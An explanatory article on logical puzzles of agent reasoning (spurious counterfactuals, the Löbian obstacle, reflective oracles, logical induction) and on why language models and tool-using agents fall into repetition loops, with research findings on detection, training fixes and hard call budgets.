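The bounded theorem gives the same result when proof length is limited, as long as the limit is high enough. A more general agent might search proofs in a fixed order until it had found a value for each action. It would make the same mistake if it found a proof of S before a proof of the correct values. A comment in the forum discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* notes that the argument depends on the agent acting on the proof, because doing so makes S true.

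The agent's proof is valid, but the agent wrongly treats "A = 10 → U = 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the 10. The statement is true only because the agent won't take the 10. Researchers call this a spurious counterfactual. It leads the agent to choose the worse option rather than stall.

One repair, the "chicken rule", makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. The agent can prove from the rules of the problem that A = 10 → U = 10. If it could also prove S, it could show that taking the $10 would give it both $0 and $10, and therefore that it won't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no proof of S. If proofs have a length limit, the agent must search far enough to find the combined proof before it acts on S. The rule also prevents the agent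 from proving in advance what it will do, even when its later plans depend on such a proof.

Another forum discussion, *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, includes a proposal to withhold the agent's source code from its proof system. Step 4 then fails because the system can't establish how the agent will react to a proof. A commenter objects that this restores a strict boundary between the agent's decisions and the rest of the world. Such an agent couldn't work out, for instance, that an exact duplicate of itself will make the same choice.

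The same commenter prefers a rule that takes the action with the highest provable minimum payoff:

A = argmax_*a* max_*u* □(A = *a* → U ≥ *u*)

To predict that this agent will take the 5, the system would have to prove that it cannot prove the 10 is worth at least 6 dollars. Since a contradictory system proves everything, this would mean proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. As written, the rule requires the agent to consider every possible proof, so a program following it would never finish. Limiting the length of the proofs lets the program finish, but the system can then prove in principle that the search fails, and whether the repair works depends on how long those proofs of failure are.

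The post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* instead has the agent compare modified copies of itself, each forced to take a particular action. The copy forced to take the 10 dollars gets more than the copy forced to take the 5, so the agent takes the 10. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* makes a similar proposal, on the grounds that a choice shouldn't look wise merely because a wise agent made it.

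This gives poor results when the world contains another copy of the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact duplicate, each forced copy faces an unmodified opponent, whose action is the same whether the copy is forced to cooperate or defect. Defecting therefore looks one point better, so both duplicates defect and get 0 points. Since they were bound to act alike, they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

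Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could distinguish genuine consequences of an action from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which the conjecture fails. None of these repairs gives a generally accepted account of what would happen if an agent took an action that it provably won't take.

### Trusting a successor

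An agent that builds a successor or rewrites its own code faces a related difficulty. Suppose the agent acts only if its proof system T proves that the action is safe. To build a faster agent that uses T in the same way, it must first prove that whatever the new agent does will be safe.

An agent that reasons in a formal theory T can easily prove that its successor will act only on proofs in T. It also needs to prove that if T proves an action safe, the action really is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this in T for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe. The agent would therefore have to examine every action its successor might take, which removes most of the benefit of building a successor.

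Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, uses "tiling" to describe agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which can do the same in turn. The problem would also arise for the Gödel machine, an earlier design described in a comment on *An introduction to Loeb's theorem in MIRI research*. This program rewrites itself when it has proved that the change is useful, and it can replace its own theorem prover.

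*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that an agent can formally trust a successor only if the successor's proof system is strictly weaker than its own. For example, an agent that uses a proof system T plus the axiom "everything T proves is true" can trust an agent that uses T alone. If an agent starts with 100 such axioms, each covering the system before it, each successor has one fewer than its parent. The hundredth successor has none, so it can't trust another agent that uses T. Designers can't solve this by adding an axiom that the whole system, including that axiom, proves only truths. The system would then prove □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ is true) for every statement φ, and by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including false ones.

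The obstacle concerns certainty, and an agent may not need to be certain. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

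### An agent that always leaves it to the next one

Too much trust in successors can also cause a stall. Imagine an endless series of agents, one for each day, each with the chance to press a button. An agent gets 1 point if it or any later agent presses the button, and pressing early earns nothing extra. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

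In the procrastination paradox, today's agent can press a button or leave it for a later agent. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that someone later will. If it trusts that proof, someone will press the button in either case, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the flaw in this reasoning to a chain of proof systems in which each asserts that the next is sound.

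A deadline removes the problem. If day 10 is the last, the agent on that day can't rely on a later one and has to press the button. The agents before it can then safely wait, because the last agent will press the button if no one else has. Without a deadline, an agent can still avoid waiting forever by assigning some probability to all its successors failing. Waiting is then worth slightly less than 1 point, so the agent presses the button at once.

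### Oracles that answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposes a way for agents to ask about one another without an endless regress. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle.

An agent asks the oracle whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a number *p*. If M always outputs either 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above *p* and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

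This freedom lets it handle a program designed to contradict it. Suppose M checks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

- If the probability were above ½, the oracle would always answer yes and M would always output 0, so the probability would be 0.
- If it were below ½, the oracle would always answer no and M would always output 1, so the probability would be 1.
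- If it is exactly ½, the oracle may answer yes half the time. M then outputs 1 half the time, as required.

Randomness plays a similar role in ordinary game theory. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A player loses if the opponent predicts their choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to define rational agents that model other agents as ordinary parts of their environment.

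The oracle always gives an answer, but the programs don't always determine what it is. If two programs each ask an oracle what the other will do and then copy it, one oracle can consistently answer that both cooperate, and another can consistently answer that both defect. If the two programs used different oracles, each could be wrong about the other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle.

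The procrastination paradox can return too. If each agent presses the button only when the oracle reports no chance of a later press, the oracle can report a chance every day and nobody ever presses it. This is possible because a program that searches for the first press never finishes, and the rules don't constrain the oracle's answers about programs that produce no output.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer to a question until it settles on the oracle's answer. But there is generally no way to tell which revision is the last. An agent that had to act after an hour would have an answer, but it might not match the oracle's.

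### Putting a price on unproved statements

Another approach, from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016), is to assign probabilities to statements that the agent has not yet proved or disproved. The method treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every share, and a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves more theorems.

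The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount of money. If a reasoner kept underpricing statements that fit some easily computed pattern, a trader could keep buying them and make unlimited profits. A logical inductor must therefore eventually learn the pattern, often long before it could check the individual statements.

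A logical inductor also learns to use frequencies when a sequence looks random. If no trader can find a useful pattern in a series of distant digits of π, like the one in Savage's bet, the inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

The approach also handles statements about its own prices. For each day *n*, let χ_*n* be the statement "today's price for χ_*n* is below *p*", where *p* is between 0 and 1 dollar. If *p* is 60 cents, the price can be clearly wrong in two ways.

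1. If the price is 50 cents, the statement is true and the share will pay 1 dollar. A trader can buy it and make a profit of 50 cents.
2. If the price is 70 cents, the statement is false and the share will pay nothing. A trader can sell it and keep the 70 cents.

Suppose the price were more than a cent away from *p* on infinitely many days. A trader could make one of these trades, wait until the share paid out or proved worthless, and then trade again. Each trade would earn at least some fixed amount, so the total profit would grow without limit. The criterion rules this out for one cent and for any smaller distance, so the price must tend to *p*.

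The price can't stay at exactly *p* from some day on, because the statement would then be false every day and a trader could profit by always selling. The price has to keep falling slightly below *p* on some days and reaching or exceeding it on others. Traders can't exploit these tiny movements because the criterion covers only strategies whose trades change continuously with the price, so a strategy can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at *p*.

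Levine suggests that such prices could help an agent that meets an unfamiliar program and has no proof of what that program will do. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) report in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that logical inductors also strongly trust their own reasoning. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because high prices are not proofs.

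*Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, so the method is computable, unlike a reflective oracle. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, because each day it has to simulate a growing collection of traders and search for prices at which their combined strategies can gain almost nothing.

The criterion also guarantees nothing about the price on any particular day. Replacing the prices for the first billion days with arbitrary numbers would change each trader's profits by only a finite amount, so the reasoner would still be a logical inductor. An agent that has to act on day 1,000 can read off a price for every statement, but the theory puts no limit on how wrong those prices may be.

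## Why do language models repeat themselves without end?

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that models produce dull, repetitive text when the software always looks for the most probable continuation. Its remedy, nucleus sampling, is now a standard setting called top-p. With a top-p of 0.9, the software picks at random among the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 90%. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's output and in its training data. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models. These models learn from chains of thought that often go back over earlier steps,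 and they sometimes repeat the same text until a token budget stops them, usually before they have given an answer.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as a loop if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. The table shows the results at temperature zero for six of the models, with "B" indicating model size in billions of parameters.

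| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Within each family, smaller models looped more. The two OpenThinker3 models are students of QwQ-32B, meaning their developers trained them on chains of thought written by that model. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the difference between 30% and 4% to errors in learning. They found similar differences on a set of difficult science questions.

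Most of the models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. Two Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems. They often got stuck after finding the answer, repeating that they were about to present it, and they found the answer more often on easy problems.

The definition of a loop strongly affects the figures. When the researchers required only ten repetitions of a ten-token string, QwQ-32B's looping rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that counted as loops only under this looser definition and found nearly all of them harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same formula.

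### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that learning errors could cause loops. The first arises when a useful step is harder to learn than a repetitive one. Suppose a proof can continue in five ways, each right for a fifth of problems. The teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7 and otherwise restates an earlier fact, which is easy to imitate. The student can't distinguish the five kinds of problem, so it has to use the same probabilities for all of them.

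In the training data, the student sees the restatement 30% of the time and each of the five useful steps 0.7/5 = 14% of the time. Training maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's choice:

0.3 log *q*₀ + 0.14 (log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + log *q*₃ + log *q*₄ + log *q*₅)

Here *q*₀ is the student's probability for the restatement, *q*₁ to *q*₅ are its probabilities for the other five steps, and all six add up to 1. The expression is largest when each probability equals the frequency in the data, so *q*₀ is 0.3 and the others are 0.14 each. In general, if the teacher repeats itself with probability *p* and the student confuses *n* useful steps with one another, the student gives the repetition probability *p* and each useful step probability (1 − *p*)/*n*.

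At temperature zero, each model always picks its most probable option. The teacher therefore always makes progress, because 0.7 is more than 0.3, while the student restates the fact, because 0.3 is more than 0.14. The student then faces the same choice and restates the fact again. Restarting wouldn't help, because the student would make the same choices again, as would a search program that makes no random choices.

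A higher temperature lets the student leave the loop. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Temperature | Restates the fact | Takes the right step | Takes a wrong step |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the student restates the fact about 400 times on average before it tries anything else. At a temperature of 1, it usually moves on at once. But at every temperature above zero, the student takes four wrong steps for each right one, because randomness doesn't help it recognise the right step.

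The researchers tested this idea by training small models to find their way through a graph. A single road leads from the start to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise jumps back to the start. The models learned every move except which path to choose at the junction. At temperature zero, they often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and they reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random.

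In another version, the training examples sometimes explored wrong paths. The model trained on them reached the goal 72% of the time at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Similarly, higher temperatures removed most of the OpenThinker3 models' loops on AIME problems, but their responses were still much longer than their teacher's.

A real chain of thought also provides some direct evidence. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on a problem about pairing letters and kept restating that the letters in each pair were in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had student and teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, but only one of the student's did. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 for the teacher and eight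 for the student. These results fit the explanation well, but they come from a single problem.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is especially hard to learn. In a second version of the graph task, each training example followed one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end and returned to the junction for another try if the path was wrong. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were close to that, but its small errors persisted, so it tended to favour the same path on every visit to the junction.

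At temperature zero, a small preference is enough to decide every choice. The model took its most-used path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. Copying its own earlier choices could be part of the reason, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because the model's second-ranked path also stayed the same from one visit to the next 60% of the time, even though the model never took that path at temperature zero.

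Temperature works much better here because the student's probabilities were already nearly right. At the higher temperatures tested, accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Changing the training data also worked. When already-tried paths had a slightly lower probability in the examples, the model stopped revisiting paths even at temperature zero.

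OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. Each attempt contained real reasoning, so the model wasn't avoiding the hard step as it had with the letters.

### Why a loop is hard to leave

Once a loop has started, each repetition makes the next more likely. Pipis and colleagues showed that this takes little training data. When one in 1,000 training examples was an endless loop, their model behaved normally at first, but its probability of going back to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Ordinary training text also contains some long repetitions.

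In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) link the effect to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In the models they examined, most attention went to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. When the recent text is all copies of one sentence, those copies have more and more influence on what comes next.

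Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to prevent repetition, can then make a loop impossible to escape. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that if the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, a top-p of 0.9 discards every alternative. If a loop is 20 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.99, the chance that it lasts another 50 rounds without top-p is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. With top-p, the loop is certain to continue as long as the probabilities stay that high. In tests on eleven models with up to 9 billion parameters, a top-p of 0.9 left no way out of 71% to 100% of the repeated passages.

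Many developers use a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A weak penalty may not outweigh the rising probability that the model assigns to repeated text, and a strong one also suppresses repetition that the text needs. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried a strong penalty on a small Gemma 4 model that was writing a Rust program. The model began to invent commands because it had already used the real ones, and 22 of 30 attempts ran to the maximum length.

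A more selective penalty called DRY grows with the length of the passage that the next token would repeat. To protect formatting, it restarts this measurement after each line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang found that this leaves loops in structured text, such as lists and data records, where these characters are common. Models also loop most in such text. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs and in none of its prose. Agents' tool calls are usually structured text, so this matters for them.

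The researchers' penalty depends on how many times the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens. Adding it to DRY reduced the number of loops in 1,800 structured outputs from 167 to 34, and none of them ran to the length limit. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Using their penalty without DRY's rule avoided this loss, and only one of the 1,800 outputs looped to the limit, but the models also produced fewer new items in lists.

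### What LoopBench measures

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench to provoke loops. It contains seven kinds of problem, 100 of each, with instructions to write out every step. Three kinds require long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, route planning on a grid, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and "logical paradoxes". The paper's example of a paradox is a puzzle about what people know, and has little to do with the liar sentence.

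The researchers distinguish number loops, in which a model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. With typical settings, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of the problems. The best closed models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, looped on about 5%. Those models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Models without reasoning training produced about as many number loops as the reasoning models, but few statement loops.

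These rates are harder to interpret because some of the problems have no solution, including at least two of the seven examples in the paper.

- In the route-planning example, each move changes the sum of the coordinates by exactly 1. The route must lead from a sum of 0 to a sum of 36, so it has to pass through a point where the sum is 3. The rules forbid all such points.
- In the paradox example, 16 logicians stand in a square grid with a number in front of each. They can see the other numbers in their row and know that the row adds up to 50, so they could work out their own number at once by subtraction. But the puzzle states that none of them knows it for 35 rounds.

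A third example is a request for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The correct answer is 9,999 followed by a decimal point and 700 zeros. Duan and colleagues count repeated digits as a loop if they fill more than 500 tokens, because they believed no problem required more than 500 digits. If a model uses one token per digit, their test would count the correct answer as a loop.

LoopBench's results on impossible tasks are still relevant because a good agent should report that a task is impossible instead of repeating itself. But these results can't show that models loop on difficult problems that have an answer.

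### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, but Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between size and looping. Their figures suggest this is largely because they combined two kinds of loop.

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
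| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

In both families, statement loops become less common as size increases, but number loops don't, and in the Qwen3 family they become more common. AIME problems rarely require long strings of digits, so Pipis and colleagues would have seen mainly statement loops. The table also shows that training matters more than size in this range, since the smallest Qwen3 model has far fewer statement loops than the largest of the other three.

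The two studies also used different sampling settings. The LoopBench figures in the table come from a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, while Pipis and colleagues used no penalty and found the largest differences at temperature zero. Duan and colleagues also tested AIME problems, but only 30, so one looping response changes a model's rate by more than three percentage points.

Later evidence mostly supports Pipis and colleagues. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined how often models that failed AIME problems had returned to a line of reasoning they had already rejected. At temperature zero, a 1.5B model did so in 83% of its failures and a 7B model in 52%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, gives a better comparison because all six models had nearly the same training. After training on example responses, the smallest model, with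 0.9 billion parameters, had a loop rate of 31.1%, compared with 5.4% for the largest, with 375 billion.

A larger model may still be more likely to stay in a loop once it enters one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) studied small, older models and found that the temperature needed to keep loops from becoming permanent rose by about half as the number of parameters grew 14-fold. Loop rates can't show this because they combine the chance of entering a loop with the chance of staying in it.

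### Detecting a loop before it starts

In statement loops, the model repeats the same ideas before it repeats the same words. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences in a chain of thought into 200 groups according to the model's internal activations. Before any text repeated exactly, the model was cycling through the same few groups with differently worded sentences. Many of these sentences began with "Wait" or "But" and expressed doubt about the reasoning so far.

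This makes an early warning possible. The researchers trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score *x*, which is higher if the activations look like those in a loop. They then kept a running total:

*S*_*i* = max(0, *S*_(*i*−1) + *x*_*i* − *r*)

The constant *r* is the average score in normal reasoning, so the total rises only when a score is above that average. An alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. For example, suppose *r* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.8 and the total must exceed it for two sentences in a row. Scores of 0.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 give totals of 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.7, so the alarm goes off at the fourth sentence.

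Across eight models, the method caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops before they began, typically more than 40 sentences ahead. It also raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of the responses that didn't loop. Without the rule about several sentences in a row, false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

These results come from test sets in which about half the responses looped. Suppose a model loops in only 1% of its responses, and the alarm catches 74% of loops with a false alarm rate of 24%. Among 1,000 responses, it would catch about seven of the ten loops and interrupt about 238 responses that weren't looping. The method is therefore useful mainly for models and tasks with many loops. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally offer to users of closed models.

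After an alarm, the researchers inserted an instruction to conclude and give an answer. This helped one model finish its reasoning in 88% of cases, compared with 80% when they waited for the text to repeat before inserting it. They didn't measure whether the answers were right.

### Training models not to loop

Developers can also remove loops through training. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a method that changes the model's behaviour at the point where a loop begins.

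1. The developers let the model answer many prompts at low temperature and collect the responses that loop.
2. In each one, they find the first token of the first repetition. Common examples are "the", "So" and "Wait".
3. They list up to 20 other tokens that the model already considered plausible at that point.
4. They train the model to give these alternatives higher scores than the token that started the loop, while a penalty keeps its other scores close to their old values.

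In the version described in *Jais 3*, training pushes each alternative only until its score is 2 higher than the looping token's, which makes it *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable. Training as a whole ends well before all the alternatives have overtaken the looping token. Liquid AI warns that training for too long degrades the model and can create new loops.

The training cut the loop rate from 10.2% to 1.4% on an early version of one of Liquid AI's models, and from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B at temperature zero. Both models also scored higher on other tests because they now reached answers that loops had prevented. After the training, both did better at low temperatures than at 1, so some of the apparent benefit of high temperatures for reasoning may have come from avoiding loops.

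The *Jais 3* developers used the same method on all six of their models, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. They measured loop rates at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which are lower than they recommend for normal use.

| Parameters | Before | After loop training | After reinforcement learning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
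| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

In the last column, size no longer predicts the loop rate, and the smallest model has the lowest rate. This is good evidence that even small models don't have to loop often. The rates could be higher on unfamiliar tasks, such as those in LoopBench, because the test prompts came from the same public collections as the training prompts, although no prompt appeared in both.

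Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce loops on its own. In *Athanor* (2026), a system of AI agents that carries out research on training, one agent found that its model often looped at temperature zero. On a set of logic puzzles, 238 of the 292 answers that reached the length limit were loops. Reinforcement learning barely changed this, because it used answers sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which rarely looped and so gave the model few loops to learn from. The agent then generated a quarter of the training answers at temperature zero and scored the looping ones zero. *DeLoop* (2026) applies preference training to the related problem of agents repeating the same action.

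Lazaridis and colleagues edited models without further training. The Gemma 4 models often looped when asked for long factual lists. Asked for all 88 constellations, the smallest one got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" 41 times. Reversing the effect of a single neuron stopped the loops on the prompts the researchers used to find it. Larger models needed changes to more components. On new prompts, the edits reduced loops across all four models from 46 in 384 responses to 12.

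The edits did not give the models the facts they lacked. When the researchers allowed longer responses, a growing share of the two larger models' remaining failures were loops in which the model spent thousands of tokens correcting itself about a fact it couldn't recall. The model rephrased the same doubt each time, so a program that looks for repeated text could miss the loop.

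## Why do tool-using agents loop, and which limits stop them?

An agent can get into an action loop even if its model's messages differ each time and look sensible. For instance, it may keep sending a request to a broken service or rewriting a file that it has no permission to save. The cause is often the program around the model, which repeats until some condition is met, even though nothing guarantees that it ever will be.

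### How an action loop forms

*When Agents Do Not Stop* traces one such loop in an open-source project called LiteRAG. The agent needs a plan from a language model, and its code must parse the text of the reply into a data structure that the rest of the program can use.

1. The program asks the model for a plan.
2. It tries to parse the reply. If this fails, it discards the error and returns to step 1.
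3. It checks the plan. If it rejects the plan, it returns to step 1.
4. Otherwise it carries on with the task.

The code has no cap on attempts, time or tokens.

This design can loop endlessly when failures share a cause. If a user's question contains a symbol that breaks the format every time, the thousandth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Testing can miss this problem if it only produces independent failures. If nine replies in ten are acceptable, the program then needs 1.1 attempts on average and fails five times in a row on only one task in 100,000. A cap of five attempts would end the endless runs early and cut off only one in 100,000 of the others.

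Tool errors can keep a loop going in the same way. Some are temporary, such as those from a busy server, and trying again makes sense. Others, such as a refused permission, will come back however often the agent tries, and a program that retries after every error will eventually hit one of these.

In other loops, the model's output decides whether to continue. One function in Bisheng, another open-source project, keeps calling a model as long as its replies request tools. If the model requests a web search, the function adds the request to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. If the model requests a different tool, the function runs a "break" command, which ends only the inner loop over the list of requests, so the outer loop calls the model again. Similarly, when a virtual assistant published by Nvidia receives an empty reply from its model, it adds the instruction "Respond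 with a real output" and calls the model again, repeating this until the reply isn't empty.

Each round uses more tokens because the conversation grows. If every round adds 1,000 tokens and the model reads the whole conversation each time, it reads 1,000 tokens in the first round and 2,000 in the second, for a total of 500 × *n* × (*n* + 1) over *n* rounds. At that rate, 40 rounds use 820,000 tokens and 400 rounds use about 80 million, almost a hundred times as many.

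Agents that work together can loop without using any tools. Two agents that answer every message they receive will keep talking after the work is finished. Developers can set the conversation to end when a message contains an agreed phrase, but this works only if a model writes that phrase. Hand-offs can also go in circles, as when a billing agent passes a customer's question to a technical agent whose instructions are to send such questions to billing.

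### Searching code for missing limits

The same study presents IAL-Scan, a program that looks for these gaps in five steps, without running the agent. "IAL" stands for "infinite agentic loop".

1. IAL-Scan translates the agent's Python code into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, loops, stored data and limits. It can do this for eight agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents.
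2. It builds a graph whose arrows show what can run after what. Many arrows come from the framework. A developer may register a tool in one file, for example, and the framework calls it later from somewhere else, so a search for ordinary loop commands would miss the connection.
3. It finds groups of points that can all reach one another along the arrows. Each group is a possible loop. IAL-Scan keeps it if the agent can enter it and if it repeatedly calls models or tools or adds to stored data.
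4. It works out what decides whether the loop continues, and whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on a model's output doesn't count as a limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reads the relevant code and filters out false alarms.

The researchers applied IAL-Scan to the repositories of 6,549 agent projects. The first four steps left 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers then checked these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In the other six, a limit covered the loop but was hard to find in the code.

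| Pattern | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or feedback from an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total. The researchers examined code rather than running agents, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents loop, and some of these loops may never occur in practice. The share of projects with such a gap is probably higher than 0.7%. Two other methods, both based on GPT-5.5, found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, but the researchers tried these methods only on the 264 projects with candidates and didn't check the other 6,285 for missed loops.

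The last filter is the least reliable part. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, GPT-5.5 kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops, while a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, kept only 41. Without the filter, four in five candidates are false alarms, but the candidates average only 1.3 per affected project, so a developer checking a single project could skip the filter and read them all.

OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent, did worse at the same job. It found 50 of the 68 loops, raised 140 alerts in total, and used about 34 times as many tokens per project as IAL-Scan. It also ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects. The comparison favours IAL-Scan, because the 68 loops are the ones IAL-Scan had found.

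The study leaves out agents that have a limit but make no progress. An agent limited to 1,000 steps would pass the check even if it spent them all on the same failing test. Finding such cases requires information about the agent's progress, which the code alone usually doesn't contain.

### Why a hard limit works

A budget that falls with every call is a ranking function, so it proves that the loop ends. If the harness gives an agent 40 calls, subtracts one before each call and refuses more calls once the budget reaches zero, the agent can make at most 40 calls, whatever the model writes or whatever errors the tools return. This doesn't conflict with the halting theorem, because the harness doesn't have to predict whether the agent would have finished by itself. But the limit also stops an agent that would have finished on its 41st call.

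The proof depends on four conditions.

- Every trip round the loop must pass through the check.
- Every trip must use up at least some fixed amount of the budget.
- Nothing may refill the budget.
- Each call must itself end.

Real programs can violate any of these conditions. A dollar budget fails the second condition if the agent keeps repeating a free tool call, or if the harness records a self-hosted model as costing nothing. A step cap fails the fourth if a tool waits forever for a reply, because the step counter stops increasing. Each tool call therefore needs its own time limit.

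The counter also has to be in code outside the model. An instruction such as "give up after five attempts" leaves the counting to the model, which may miscount or ignore the limit. If the agent shortens its record to save space, the earlier attempts may also disappear from the text the model reads.

### How limits fail

The most common agent frameworks include limits. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop*, LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, and its documentation warns that removing it may cause infinite loops. OpenAI's Agents SDK stops with an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns, and LangGraph and CrewAI also have caps. These limits help. For example, one of IAL-Scan's six false alarms was a loop already limited to three iterations by default. Yet the researchers confirmed loops in projects built with all eight frameworks, because developers can leave a limit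 out, switch it off or put it in the wrong place.

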